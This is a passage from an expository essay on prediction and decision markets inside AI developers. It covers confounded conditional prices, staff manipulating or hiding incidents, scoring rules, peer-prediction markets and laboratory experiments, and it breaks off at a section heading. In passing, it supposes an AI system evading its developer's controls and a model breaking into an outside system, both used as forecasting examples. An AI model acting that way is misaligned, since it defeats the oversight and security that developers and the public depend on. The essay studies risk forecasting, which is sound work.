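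IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* cites independent testing that found SciCast more accurate than existing benchmarks by "up to 40%". That figure describes the most favourable comparison rather than the typical one. It also doesn't separate the effect of conditional trading from that of drawing on thousands of scientists and engineers.

It is less clear how much people used conditional trades, because the 2018 history by Laskey and colleagues doesn't count them separately from ordinary forecasts. The history does report that SciCast had a fallback method for users whose linked bets overlapped too much for an exact check of their worst possible result, and that the system very rarely needed it. So few people seem to have built up large webs of related bets. The two projects showed that combinatorial markets can run at scale, but they are much weaker evidence that ordinary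 forecasters will supply the conditional information these markets can hold.

### Why a conditional price is not an effect

Managers would most like to use conditional forecasts to choose between options. Hanson has proposed running organisations and even governments this way, which he calls "futarchy". People would trade on the outcome of each option, and the organisation or government would choose the option with the best price. But that option can be the wrong choice even when the conditional prices are correct.

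Suppose an AI developer can either release a model on schedule or delay it for more safety work. Some of its models have serious hidden problems ("bad" models) and the rest do not. Managers usually find out which kind they have, but traders know only these averages:

| | Share of models | Managers delay | Incident risk if released | Incident risk if delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 20% | 90% | 30% | 20% |
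| Good | 80% | 10% | 3% | 2% |

Delay cuts the risk by a third for both kinds of model. Out of 1,000 models, managers delay 180 bad ones and 80 good ones, which lead to 36 and 1.6 incidents on average, or 14.5% of the 260 delayed models. They release the other 20 bad models and 720 good ones, which lead to 6 and 21.6 incidents, or 3.7% of the 740 released. Market prices that reflected all this information would therefore put the risk at 14.5% given delay and 3.7% given release. A manager who took the difference between the two prices as the effect of delay would wrongly conclude that delay makes an incident about four times as likely.

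Both prices are correct. An insurer who knows only that the developer has delayed a model should put the probability of an incident at 14.5%, because a delayed model is probably bad. The manager is asking what would happen if the company delayed a model regardless of its kind. The risk would be 5.6% if the company delayed every model and 8.4% if it released every model.

The blogger dynomight made this objection in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) and credits a 2015 post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, with an early general statement of it. The market estimates P(A|B), the chance of A when one observes B, but the manager needs P(A|do(B)), the chance of A when one brings B about. For example, people with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they also tend to be richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised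 trials suggest that the vitamin itself has little effect.

The problem remains even if the company promises to follow the prices, so that managers' private knowledge plays no part in the decision. In an example from dynomight, coin A has a 60% chance of heads. Somebody has rigged coin B to give the same result on every flip, and traders think there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. People trade contracts on each coin that pay $1 for heads, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price, and buyers of the other coin's contracts get a refund. Coin A is the better choice, but traders will pay more for B. If somebody discovers before the market closes how B lands, its buyers will win if the answer is heads, and if it is tails, the price will collapse and they will get their money back.

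A reader of the post replied that this makes the prices of unlikely options unreliable, but doesn't show that the market will choose the wrong one. But the market can choose wrongly if the decision might come before the discovery. dynomight later described a version in which the organiser might, on any day, either settle the market or reveal what kind of coin B is, with equal probability. Before either happens, a trader who cares only about average winnings should pay about 74 cents for B. Even if B had only a 45% chance of being the heads kind, it would still beat A, at 62 cents to 60, so a market settled before the reveal would flip a coin with a 45% chance of heads instead of one with a 60% chance.

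### Randomising, disclosing and waiting

The most reliable fix is randomization, which medical researchers also use. Suppose the developer decides 10% of its releases by coin toss, and conditional contracts count only for those. Bad and good models are then equally likely to be delayed, so the prices settle at 5.6% for delay and 8.4% for release, which are the numbers the manager needed.

But each contract now depends on a condition with a 5% chance, so traders get refunds 95% of the time. The developer would also have to release some models that its managers believe are bad, which would raise the share of bad models it releases from 10% to 14%. Few safety teams would accept that. They might accept a coin toss when managers are undecided, or to set the length of a delay, but the prices would then apply only to those decisions.

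Randomisation also solves the problem of any attempts by traders to steer the decision. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues imagine a manager who will hire whichever of two developers looks more likely to finish a project on time. The market puts developer A at 60% and developer B at 80%. An expert believes the right numbers are 70% and 80%. If the expert honestly raises A to 70%, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing, because the market on A is void. The expert does better by also pushing B below 70%. The manager then hires A, and the expert is rewarded for improving A's forecast.

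Their solution is to give every option some chance of being chosen and to divide each forecaster's score by that chance. If an option has a 5% chance, scores for forecasts about it are multiplied by twenty if the manager chooses it. On average, the larger score offsets the lower chance, so the forecaster has nothing to gain by influencing the choice. Chen and colleagues prove that no payment scheme can guarantee honest forecasts about every option if even one of them has no chance of being chosen, so a manager who wants that guarantee can't always pick the option that looks best.

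A manager can make the chance of a bad choice small, but doing so increases the largest possible loss. With b = 100 and an opening probability of 15%, that loss is $190 on an ordinary market. For an option with a 5% chance of being chosen, the score is multiplied by 20 and the largest loss rises to about $3,800. For an option with a 0.1% chance, it is about $190,000. The result also assumes that forecasters don't care which option is chosen, but employees waiting for a model release usually do. In a later version of the work, Chen, Ruberry and Shnayder also consider asking one expert to recommend an action, which is simpler but doesn't combine what different people know.

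In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson replies to dynomight that the bias in the coin examples arises only when new information arrives after traders set the price and somebody then uses it to make the decision. He agrees that prices in both versions of the coin market would be badly biased and that acting on them naively would be a mistake. But he says he has discussed the problem since 1999 and that organisers can avoid it in practice. They can do so by letting people who have the decision-makers' information trade, and by announcing the time of the decision just before making it, so that traders need not worry about what might come out in between.

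In the release example, this means telling traders whether the model is bad before they trade. They would then price an incident at 20% given delay and 30% given release for a bad model, and at 2% given delay and 3% given release for a good one. Both pairs of prices correctly show the benefit of delay. An AI developer could get close to this by circulating its safety evaluations, opening the market for a day and holding the release meeting immediately afterwards.

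This works less well the more the managers keep to themselves. If they release a model that looks bad on the published evaluations, traders may reasonably suspect that the managers know something reassuring, and the release price will reflect that suspicion. Security and legal concerns will sometimes prevent full disclosure. Letting managers trade can bring their knowledge into the price without a public announcement, but it also lets them bet on a decision they control.

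When the decision date isn't known in advance, Hanson proposes holding a market just before each possible date, with "wait" as one of the options. A developer that reviews a release every month would ask for forecasts of what happens if it releases now, cancels, or waits until the next review. This removes the incentive behind the 74-cent price, but every review needs its own market, with enough subsidy and attentive traders to produce three meaningful prices.

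Another approach, which Alexander attributes to researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), is to build a causal forecast out of many conditional ones. In the release example, traders would forecast incidents separately for bad and good models under each decision. Weighting the answers by 20% and 80% gives 5.6% and 8.4% again, without any coin tosses. Combinatorial markets can in principle hold all these forecasts, but only 2% of models are both bad and released, so bets on that combination would nearly always end in a refund. The calculation also works only if the forecasts include everything that affects both the decision and the risk. Ten yes-or-no factors would mean 1,024 branches, far too many for people to fill in, although AI forecasters might manage it.

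dynomight does not think that conditional markets are worthless, and would like to see more of them. The advice is to treat them like observational statistics, as one piece of evidence that a decision-maker should read sceptically. That seems right for most internal uses. A large gap between two conditional prices is a good reason to ask traders what they think the decision would reveal about the model.

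### Conditional forecasts of AI risk

FRI has used conditional forecasts on AI risk in two ways. One is the conditional tree, which is meant to identify which questions are worth asking now. Forecasters start from a distant question, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century, and look for nearer events that would change their answer. They then estimate the probability of the distant outcome if each nearer event happens and if it doesn't. They can repeat this to add branches.

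The Brier score gives a simple way to compare candidates. Say that the chance of the catastrophe is 5%, and consider two possible early signs:

| | Chance of the sign | Catastrophe if it appears | Catastrophe if it does not | Average improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new AI law | 50% | 4% | 6% | 0.0001 |
| An AI system evades its developer's controls | 10% | 23% | 3% | 0.0036 |

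The last column is the variance of the conditional forecasts, which is how much a forecaster's expected score improves on learning the answer. By that measure, the second question is 36 times as informative, although its answer will probably be No. The two conditional forecasts in each row, weighted by the probability of each answer, must average 5%, so readers can check them for consistency. An organisation could use the same calculation to decide which near misses its staff should forecast. But forecasters supply all the inputs, so a tree shows which events they expect to be informative, and they may be wrong.

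The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also used conditional forecasts in a 2025 study of biological risk, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The panel consisted of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters, whom FRI chose for their results in geopolitical tournaments. Of the experts, 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Participants estimated how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people, first as things stood and then under various assumptions about what AI could do and which safeguards were in place.

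| Assumption | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% |

The generalists gave similar answers on the effect of AI capabilities. The safeguards in the last row were keeping the most advanced models proprietary, protecting them against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions), and legally requiring companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

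Most participants expected AI to reach the virology threshold only after 2030. But FRI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also achieved a second capability in the study, strong performance on long questions about creating biological threats.

The error affects how to read the table. If a single consistent forecaster put the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% given that the threshold was met, they could give the threshold at most a 20% chance of being met, since 0.3 is a fifth of 1.5. Panel medians need not follow this rule exactly, but the low baseline is consistent with the late date at which most participants expected the threshold to be met. Once o3 had passed the test, anyone who trusted the panel's conditional forecast should have raised their estimate from 0.3% to 1.5%.

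The causal problem is again a reason to hesitate before making that move. Someone who thinks AI won't match top virologists until the 2030s, when asked to imagine it doing so by early 2026, will probably picture a system that is far more capable in other ways too, so the 1.5% may include the risk from those other abilities. If the test turned out to be easier than the experts supposed, passing it is less alarming than they thought. The estimate for safeguards needs similar care, because a world with strict laws on DNA orders may differ from ours in other ways, perhaps because it has had a serious scare.

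The outcome in 2028 also won't settle which number was better. If no such epidemic occurs, a forecast of 0.3% will have a Brier score of 0.000009 and one of 1.5% will have a score of 0.000225, both nearly perfect. The study is best read as a record of what informed people believed, with clear reason for caution about their sense of timing.

Intermediate questions can provide some of the missing feedback. The research group Active Site ran a randomised trial of how access to language models affects people's skills in a biology laboratory, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked forecasters to predict the results. According to FRI's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the generalists were more accurate than the specialists in biosecurity and virology. Most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of a large outbreak in 2028 after seeing the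 results. They also said that an outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement from using AI. Their estimates of the outbreak risk converged after they saw the trial results and one another's forecasts, though people can converge by copying each other as well as by learning from the same evidence.

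## Outcomes that staff can influence and outcomes that may never be settled

The mechanisms described so far work best when forecasters cannot influence an event and somebody eventually rules on whether it happened. Sales forecasts come close to meeting these conditions, but forecasts of AI risk often don't, because staff can cause, prevent or conceal many of the incidents, and the worst outcomes may leave nobody to settle a forecast.

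### Betting on an event one can change

Outcome manipulation means changing an event, or the way people report it, to profit from a forecast. Suppose an AI developer runs a market on whether its security team will log an incident this quarter, and an employee has bought 200 No contracts at 90 cents each. In the last week of the quarter, the employee discovers that a model has broken into an outside system. The contracts pay nothing if the employee reports this at once, but $200 if the employee waits until the new quarter, a delay of a week at most that may not feel like concealment.

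If the market is still open, the employee can also profit from reporting. The table assumes a logarithmic market maker with b = 100 and a current price of 10%.

| What the employee does next | Gain from that point on |
|---|---|
| Reports at once | $0 |
| Keeps quiet until the next quarter | $200 |
| Keeps quiet and buys more No, moving the price to 1% | $210 |
| Buys Yes, moving the price to 99%, then reports | $229 |

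The last option earns slightly more than the others, but it costs $450 up front. Staying silent would earn more for someone with only $100 to spend, for someone with more than about 220 No contracts, and for anyone if trading had already closed. The profit on Yes contracts also has a drawback, since it would equally reward someone who staged an incident.

Ottaviani and Sørensen modelled a market of this kind in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (2007). Their traders start with different opinions, receive private evidence and dislike risk. Each trader chooses a position and an amount of manipulation, m, which is added to the log-odds of the event, so a negative m makes the event less likely. Manipulation costs the same in either direction, and each further step costs more than the last.

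As one would expect, people who bet on the event push it up and people who bet against it push it down. When two traders are equally averse to risk, each keeps pushing until the cost of a little more manipulation equals

(π − p) / A

where π is the trader's own probability, p is the price and A measures aversion to risk. Bolder traders hold larger positions, so they manipulate more. A trader who agrees with the price has no position and no reason to interfere.

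Traders betting for and against an incident don't usually cancel out each other's efforts to influence it. If one trader puts the chance of an incident at 20% and the other at 5%, the price is 10.3%. The first trader's estimate is 9.7 percentage points from the price and the second's is 5.3, so the first pushes harder for the incident than the second pushes against it. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that with two such traders the net push is towards the incident whenever the price is below 50%. Read literally, this means that a market on a rare incident makes the incident more likely.

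That conclusion depends on the assumption that raising the chance of an outcome is as easy as lowering it. Holding back a report takes almost no effort, whereas causing a breach is difficult and may be a crime, so the market probably makes logged incidents less likely overall. Either way, the price the manager sees may correctly describe the chance of a log entry, but the market has altered that chance.

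The model doesn't show how often people would do this, and there is little field evidence. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) distinguishes manipulated from normal trading cycles, so the problem isn't purely theoretical. In a chapter of Hahn and Tetlock's *Information Markets* (2006), Hanson looked for cases of people committing sabotage to profit from trades. The closest case he found was that of Roger Duronio, a PaineWebber employee who bought $20,000 of options that would pay if the company's share price fell, then set off malicious code on 1,000 of its computers in 2002. The code caused $3 million in damage, but the share price didn't fall and investigators soon caught him. Hanson thinks such sabotage is rare because the people able to commit it seldom have enough capital to profit. He adds that small internal markets offer less money than financial markets, but one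 person can more easily control the events they cover.

### Paying people so that harm never pays

Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, call a mechanism "principal-aligned" if it never rewards a forecaster for making things worse for the organisation (the principal). For a single harmful event, let G(p) be the average payment to an honest forecaster when the event's true chance is p. G must never rise as p rises, so that a forecaster who can make the event more likely does not gain by doing so.

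Ordinary scoring rules can reward a forecaster for causing an incident. If an organiser pays $100 minus $100 times the Brier score, an honest forecaster expects $91 when the chance of an incident is 10%, $75 when it is 50% and $100 when it is certain. A forecaster who could turn the 10% chance into a certainty would therefore raise their expected payment by $9.

The organiser can fix this by adding a bonus that everyone receives if no incident occurs. The bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, so honesty still pays best. A $10 bonus removes the gain for someone who starts at 10%, and a $100 bonus removes it from any starting point. But each person who could do harm needs their own bonus. With twenty forecasters, the $100 bonuses alone would cost $2,000 in a quarter without incidents. Shi and colleagues prove more generally that, with n forecasters, an aligned mechanism must pay out roughly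 n times as much as an ordinary one in the worst case.

When an incident log settles the forecasts, no payment rule can reward accuracy without also giving staff a reason to cause incidents or hide them. A bonus for "no incident logged", for example, discourages people from causing incidents but encourages them to hide any that occur. G must not rise with the chance of a log entry, or it would reward people for causing incidents that will be logged, and it must not fall, or it would reward them for hiding incidents. Only a constant G meets both conditions, and it gives no reward for accuracy. An organiser who wants honest forecasts from people who can both cause and conceal incidents therefore needs a source of settlement that those people don't control.

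### Careers, shares and the manager's decision

A release bonus can easily outweigh a payment for accuracy, and the problem is worse when the forecast determines whether the release goes ahead. Suppose a developer will delay a release if an engineer puts the chance of a serious incident at 5% or more. The engineer believes it is 10%, but a delay would cost them about $10,000 in bonus, share value and promotion prospects. Reporting just under 5% worsens their expected Brier score by only about 0.0025. The developer would have to pay about $4 million per point of Brier score to offset the $10,000.

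Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, proposes compensating the forecaster instead. The company pays the engineer $10,000 whenever the forecast triggers a delay, in addition to a normal accuracy payment. The engineer no longer cares which decision the manager makes, so the accuracy payment can encourage an honest forecast.

This requires the company to know what the delay would cost the engineer. If the true cost is $6,000, the engineer gains $4,000 by raising a false alarm. Boutilier shows that a company with imperfect knowledge can't guarantee honesty in general, although it can limit how far forecasters will misreport. The rewards for accuracy matter most near the threshold where the decision changes. Even so, few companies would want to negotiate with each employee over compensation for bad news.

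Owning company shares gives employees a reason to prevent incidents and also a reason to keep them out of the log. An employee with $1 million of company stock loses $10,000 if a public incident cuts the price by 1%. Chen, Gao and colleagues, in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, describe a further problem when a forecast informs a decision. Traders who suspect that others have outside interests may stop trusting the price, and the market may then fail to combine what traders know.

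### Forecasts that change what happens

A forecast can be wrong because somebody acted on it. Suppose an incident has a 10% chance of happening if nobody intervenes, and the security team steps in whenever the forecast reaches 5%, which cuts the chance to 2%. A forecast of 10% would be too high because the team would step in, and a forecast of 2% would be too low because it wouldn't, so no single forecast can be correct. After a hundred such warnings of 10%, about two incidents would have occurred, and the forecasters would look like alarmists.

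*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models forecasts that influence their own outcomes by letting a forecast p change the true probability to φ(p). Proper scoring rules can then reward manipulation, because forecasters score better when outcomes are easier to predict. For example, suppose a team has a 95% chance of missing a safety deadline, but its manager will add staff if the forecast reaches 80%, which would reduce that chance to 50%. A forecaster can then score better by reporting 79%, so that the manager doesn't add staff and the team probably misses the deadline.

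| Forecast | Manager's response | Chance of missing the deadline | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Adds staff | 50% | 0.4525 |
| 79% | Does nothing | 95% | 0.0731 |

A forecaster who cares only about the score says 79% and lets the team fail. In the incident example, the same motive happens to favour a warning because the intervention makes the outcome more certain, but an organiser can't rely on that.

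A manager can ask for two conditional forecasts, one with extra staff and one without, so that both numbers are meaningful, but forecasters may still try to steer the manager towards the more predictable option. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* shows that competition can remove this motive. The manager pays each of two forecasters their own score minus the other's. If both know the same things and answer honestly, the difference is zero whichever option the manager chooses, so neither gains by steering. The method needs two well-informed forecasters, which a small safety team may not have.

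### Which safeguards help

Small prizes are the easiest protection against outcome manipulation, because few people would risk dismissal for $20. But small prizes give forecasters little reason to do research, and they don't remove any incentive to manipulate outcomes that comes from bonuses or shares.

Position limits allow larger stakes. In Hanson's chapter, an employee expects to gain at least $200 in professional reputation if a project finishes on time, and the company considers $100 enough to deter sabotage. The employee is therefore allowed to pay $50 for a contract that pays $100 if the project is late, and would still be at least $100 better off if it finished on time than if it were late. Staff with no such stake would first receive a bonus that depends on success, and could then trade it down to zero but no further. The limit works only if people can't trade through friends or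 second accounts, and the company has to estimate what reputation is worth. Hanson also suggests letting investigators see who made which trades after a suspicious event. The prospect of an investigation would probably deter more people than a carefully set limit.

A stricter rule forbids bets against safety altogether. On a question about a safety deadline, staff could buy contracts that pay if the team meets it, but not contracts that pay if the team misses it. Pessimists would then have to stay out, and the price would leave out the bad news that managers most need. The rule is also hard to apply to questions about the incident log, because a No bet gives staff a reason to keep quiet about incidents and a Yes bet gives them a reason to cause trouble. If auditors check every entry, allowing only Yes bets may be less harmful, because a false or staged incident leaves evidence and a missing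 report often doesn't.

Questions about outside events avoid most of these problems. Staff can't easily affect whether a rival has a breach or a legislature passes a bill, although a company's lobbyists might influence the bill. But staff also have less inside knowledge to contribute on these questions.

For internal incidents, the most useful safeguard is probably to separate forecasters from the people who investigate and log incidents. Chakraborty and Das, in *Trading On A Rigged Game*, find that a market whose traders affect the outcome has two types of equilibrium, and that the type depends on whether some of the people who decide the outcome are unlikely to trade. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) describes a result of this kind in which the good equilibria occur only when some deciders probably stay out. Separation has the drawback of excluding the investigators, who know the most. A company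 could still pay them a flat fee for forecasts, which would give them no reason to distort the log but would not reward accuracy.

### When nobody will collect

In September 2026, after a colleague resigned with a warning about superintelligence, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger publicly estimated the chance that AI kills all humans. McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, reports the estimate as more than 10% within the next decade. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, adds that Hubinger considered current risks low and ties the figure to a future without proper safeguards. Anyone writing a forecasting question on this would have to specify whether that condition applies.

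Even a perfectly worded question would not produce a useful score. If humanity survives until 2036, forecasts of 10% and 0.1% will both score well, as with the epidemic forecasts for 2028. If humanity doesn't survive, nobody will calculate the score. A forecaster who cares only about their score would therefore do best to say 0%, whatever they believe. A market has the same problem, because a contract that pays only if humanity dies out is worth nothing to a buyer who won't be alive to collect.

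Less extreme questions can also take too long to settle. At 5% interest, $1 in five years is worth 78 cents today. Suppose contracts on a catastrophe short of extinction pay out only after five years, and a trader believes the catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening in that time. The trader should pay at most 7.8 cents for Yes and 70.5 cents for No. If the market requires the two prices to add up to $1, the trader won't buy either contract while the Yes price is between 7.8 and 29.5 cents. The organiser could pay interest on the money traders have tied up, which would close most of this gap.

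Paying interest doesn't make forecasters patient, and neither does using points instead of money. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) quotes a forecaster in the top 1% on the public platform CSET-Foretell, who was answering a question about US antitrust action against large technology companies. A Yes could earn points soon, but a No would probably take five years to settle, and by then the forecaster "wouldn't care" about the result. Someone in that position has a reason to forecast too high, and so does an employee who faces a similar question and expects to change jobs within five years.

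### Paying for surprising answers

Several mechanisms avoid the wait by scoring people against one another. The oldest of the three discussed here is the Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004. Each person answers a question and also predicts how others will answer. The organiser then scores each answer by

ln(actual share giving that answer / predicted share)

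where the predicted share is an average (the geometric mean) of everyone's predictions. A second payment rewards people for predicting the shares well.

Suppose a company asks 200 staff whether they think the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is above 5%. Everyone predicts that 25% will say Yes, but 40% do. Each Yes scores ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, and each No scores ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. The method therefore rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

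This can reward honesty because a person's own view is evidence about what others think. Worried employees should expect a larger share of their colleagues to be worried than unworried employees do. The average prediction mixes the two groups' estimates, so each person expects their own true answer to be more common than people predict on average. The argument assumes that the group is large, that its members start from the same prior beliefs, and that people with the same opinion draw the same conclusions about everyone else.

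The score is never checked against the truth about catastrophe. If all 200 employees have relied on the same faulty safety evaluation, they can answer honestly, collect their payments and all be wrong. Collusion can also distort the result. If 60 of the employees who would have said No agree to say Yes, the Yes share rises to 70% and each Yes scores 1.03. Most employees would then seem worried to the manager, when only 40% are.

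Honest answers can be hard to combine, too. Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective Intelligence in Science*, note that one could use the Bayesian truth serum to ask for the probability that humanity survives past 2100. But they give an example with three equally likely explanations. One expert has ruled out the second, and another has ruled out the third. Both honestly give the first a probability of 1/2, although their combined evidence shows that it is true. Publishing the answers and asking again may not help, because the experts will stay at 1/2 if they wrongly assume that they have the same evidence.

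### Paying for agreement with another group

Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and co-authors proposed in 2021, is easier to explain to staff. The organiser divides forecasters into two groups that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast, and the organiser pays more for closer predictions. If everyone expects the other group to try to estimate the true answer, the simplest way to match its median is to do the same.

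The method works poorly when someone knows something the others don't. Suppose an engineer has seen a failed test and believes the risk is 15%, but expects the other group, which hasn't seen the test, to say 4%. With a squared penalty, the engineer would expect to lose 0.0121 by reporting 15% and nothing by reporting 4%. The method therefore discourages the private warnings that are a main reason for asking staff. It suits questions on which both groups have the same documents and mainly need to reason carefully about them.

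Two groups who trust the same bad evaluation will agree with each other, so their shared mistake again goes unpunished. They can also coordinate without conspiring. If the chief executive has publicly put the risk at 1%, everyone can say 1% and collect full payment without doing any work.

### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that tries to keep private information in play. It works as follows:

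1. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own probability.
2. After each forecast, the market ends with a small fixed probability.
3. The organiser treats the last forecast, r, as a stand-in for the truth.
4. The last k forecasters receive a flat fee. Everyone before them earns r ln(q′/q) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q′)/(1 − q)), where q is the forecast they found and q′ the one they left.

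If an engineer moves the forecast from 5% to 10% and the market ends at 12%, the engineer earns 0.036 points, or $3.56 if the organiser pays $100 per point. If later forecasters return the forecast to 5%, the engineer loses $1.67. In the failed-test example, the engineer has a reason to speak up, because later forecasters will see the 15% and can take it into account.

If people were paid simply for agreeing with the next forecaster, they could exaggerate to pull that person towards a more confident forecast, because a rough match pays more when both forecasts are confident. Srinivasan and colleagues deal with this by placing at least k other forecasters between each paid forecast and the one that settles it. The new evidence these forecasters bring dilutes the effect of any exaggeration.

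The number of later forecasters needed may be large. Suppose each forecaster sees a warning sign 70% of the time if a catastrophe is coming and 30% of the time if it isn't. Srinivasan and colleagues' formula then requires 45 later forecasters to guarantee that a person expects the final forecast to be within one percentage point of their own belief. If the figures are 90% and 10%, it requires 11. A twenty-person safety team could supply 11 later forecasters but not 45.

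The proof also assumes that forecasters are rational, that they start from the same prior beliefs, and that their evidence is independent once the outcome is known. *Carroll Mechanisms* concludes that such markets can't be truthful without the common prior. Colleagues who read the same reports and attend the same meetings don't have evidence that is independent in this way. If they share an error, the last forecast will contain it too, and the earlier forecasts will be rewarded for agreeing with it.

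An employee who lazily repeats the previous forecast earns nothing, because they haven't improved on it. But employees can profit by colluding. If one moves the forecast from 5% to 50% and friends keep it there until the market ends, that employee earns $83. The friends who forecast last lose nothing by helping, since they receive the flat fee whatever they say.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Srinivasan and colleagues, 2024) calls a market settled by its own final price a "bubble without a fundamental value". In a 2019 market on whether scientific findings would replicate, prices predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, and the organisers used final prices to pay traders because the replications were taking too long. The paper rejects this as a success for such markets because the traders had believed that real results would settle it. It describes tests of related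 mechanisms as few, with mixed results, and names experiments on its own mechanism as the most important next step.

Osipov and Osipov propose adding a chat to a play-money market that settles by a random draw, in which the final price is the probability of Yes. Participants would have a reason to post evidence that persuades others to move the price. A manager could then read the arguments instead of relying on the price alone, which seems valuable for a question about catastrophe even if the payments are imperfect.

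### Nearer events as proxies

A proxy is an event that can be settled soon and gives evidence about the distant outcome, like the early signs in a conditional tree. Forecasters are scored in the ordinary way against what actually happens, so they lose money if they share an error, and they can't change the answer by colluding unless they can change the event.

Even an accurate forecast of the proxy leaves uncertainty about how the proxy is linked to the catastrophe. In the earlier example, the chance of catastrophe was 23% if an AI system evaded its developer's controls and 3% if none did. If a well-calibrated market now gives the evasion a 30% chance, the overall risk is 0.3 × 23% + 0.7 × 3%, or 9%. But if the 23% should have been 5%, the overall risk is 3.6%, and if it should have been 40%, the risk is 14.1%.

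Several proxies are better than one because they can cover different routes to a catastrophe. An organisation could use the slower or weaker methods only to estimate the link between the proxies and the catastrophe. For instance, it could have two outside groups estimate that link through reciprocal scoring and publish their reasons. The organisation would then at least know which part of its final estimate had been tested.

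Staff can also influence proxies inside the company. A near miss is easier to conceal than a disaster, and a team that knows which warning sign managers are watching may suppress it without reducing the danger. Incidents at other developers and evaluations by outside laboratories are harder for staff to alter, so they make better proxies even when they are less closely tied to the company's own models.

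## Experiments with few traders and with manipulators

If an AI developer's staff put the chance of an incident at 6%, nobody can tell afterwards whether that was the best forecast their combined knowledge allowed. Laboratory experiments make this check possible because the experimenter decides what each person knows. In a 1988 experiment by the economists Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder, traders bought and sold an asset that would pay one of three amounts. The experimenters ruled out one of the two wrong amounts for half the traders and the other wrong amount for the rest. No trader knew the right amount, but together they had enough information to work it out, and prices moved towards it.

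Plott and Sunder's traders pooled their information in some market designs, such as one with a contract for every outcome, but not in others, according to *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026). *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) summarises later laboratory work, which found that pooling is more likely when traders have used the market repeatedly and all know what the contracts pay. Staff who trade only a few times a year would lack that practice.

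### Groups of three

In *Prediction Market Alternatives for Complex Environments*, Healy, Ledyard and colleagues (2008) presented the experiments that most closely resemble the situation of a small safety team. They put Caltech undergraduates into groups of three, paid each student about $35, and compared four ways of combining what the three knew.

In the simple task, the experimenters picked one of two coins at random. One lands heads 20% of the time and the other 40%. Each student privately saw two, three or four flips of the chosen coin, and the group had to forecast another flip. Suppose the three students see no heads in two flips, one in three, and three in four. If they reason correctly, their forecasts of heads are 27%, 31% and 37%, which average 32%. Somebody who had seen all nine flips would forecast 36%. Healy and colleagues treated this full-information forecast as the right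 answer. They measured a group's error as the square root of the summed squared differences between its forecast and the right answer across all outcomes.

The complex task used three coins in an unknown order. One landed heads 20% of the time and the other two 40%. Students could tell the two 40% coins apart only because one of them matched the 20% coin on two throws out of three. Each student saw three, five or seven throws of all three coins, and the group forecast another throw, which had eight possible results. A safety team that wants to know whether a law will pass, a release will slip and an incident will occur also faces eight combinations and has to work out how the events are linked.

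The four mechanisms were:

- a double auction, which is an order book for each outcome, without a subsidy;
- pari-mutuel betting, as at a racetrack, where all stakes go into a pool that the people who backed the actual outcome share;
- the logarithmic market scoring rule;
- an iterated poll, in which everyone gives a probability for every outcome, sees the group's average and answers again, for five rounds. Everyone then receives the same payment, based on the log score of the final average.

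Each group used two of the mechanisms for eight periods each, giving 32 periods per mechanism in each task.

| Mechanism | Error, two outcomes | Error, eight outcomes | Moved the wrong way, eight outcomes | Beat the starting forecast, eight outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated poll | 0.266 | 0.418 | 9% | 31% |
| Market scoring rule | 0.419 | 0.527 | 22% | 25% |
| Pari-mutuel | 0.295 | 0.605 | 30% | 4% |
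| Double auction | 0.262 | 0.696 | 41% | 0% |

In the simple task, the double auction did best, but the poll was about as good. The market scoring rule did worst, though the gap could be due to chance. With eight outcomes, the double auction did worst, clearly behind both the poll and the market scoring rule. The poll had the lowest error, but its lead over the market scoring rule was too small to be reliable. *Prediction Markets* (2010), the team's published article, reports the same main result, that the iterated poll outperforms the double auction when information is complex.

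The last column shows that in the complex task even the poll beat the starting forecast in fewer than a third of the periods, so a manager who ignored the group and used the starting forecast would usually have done better. The starting forecast is what a student could calculate from the instructions before seeing any flips, much like a base rate. These were inexperienced students, and only four groups used each mechanism in each task, so one confused person could affect the results a lot. But an organisation with three forecasters should still compare their record with a simple base rate before relying on them.

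### Why more outcomes change the ranking

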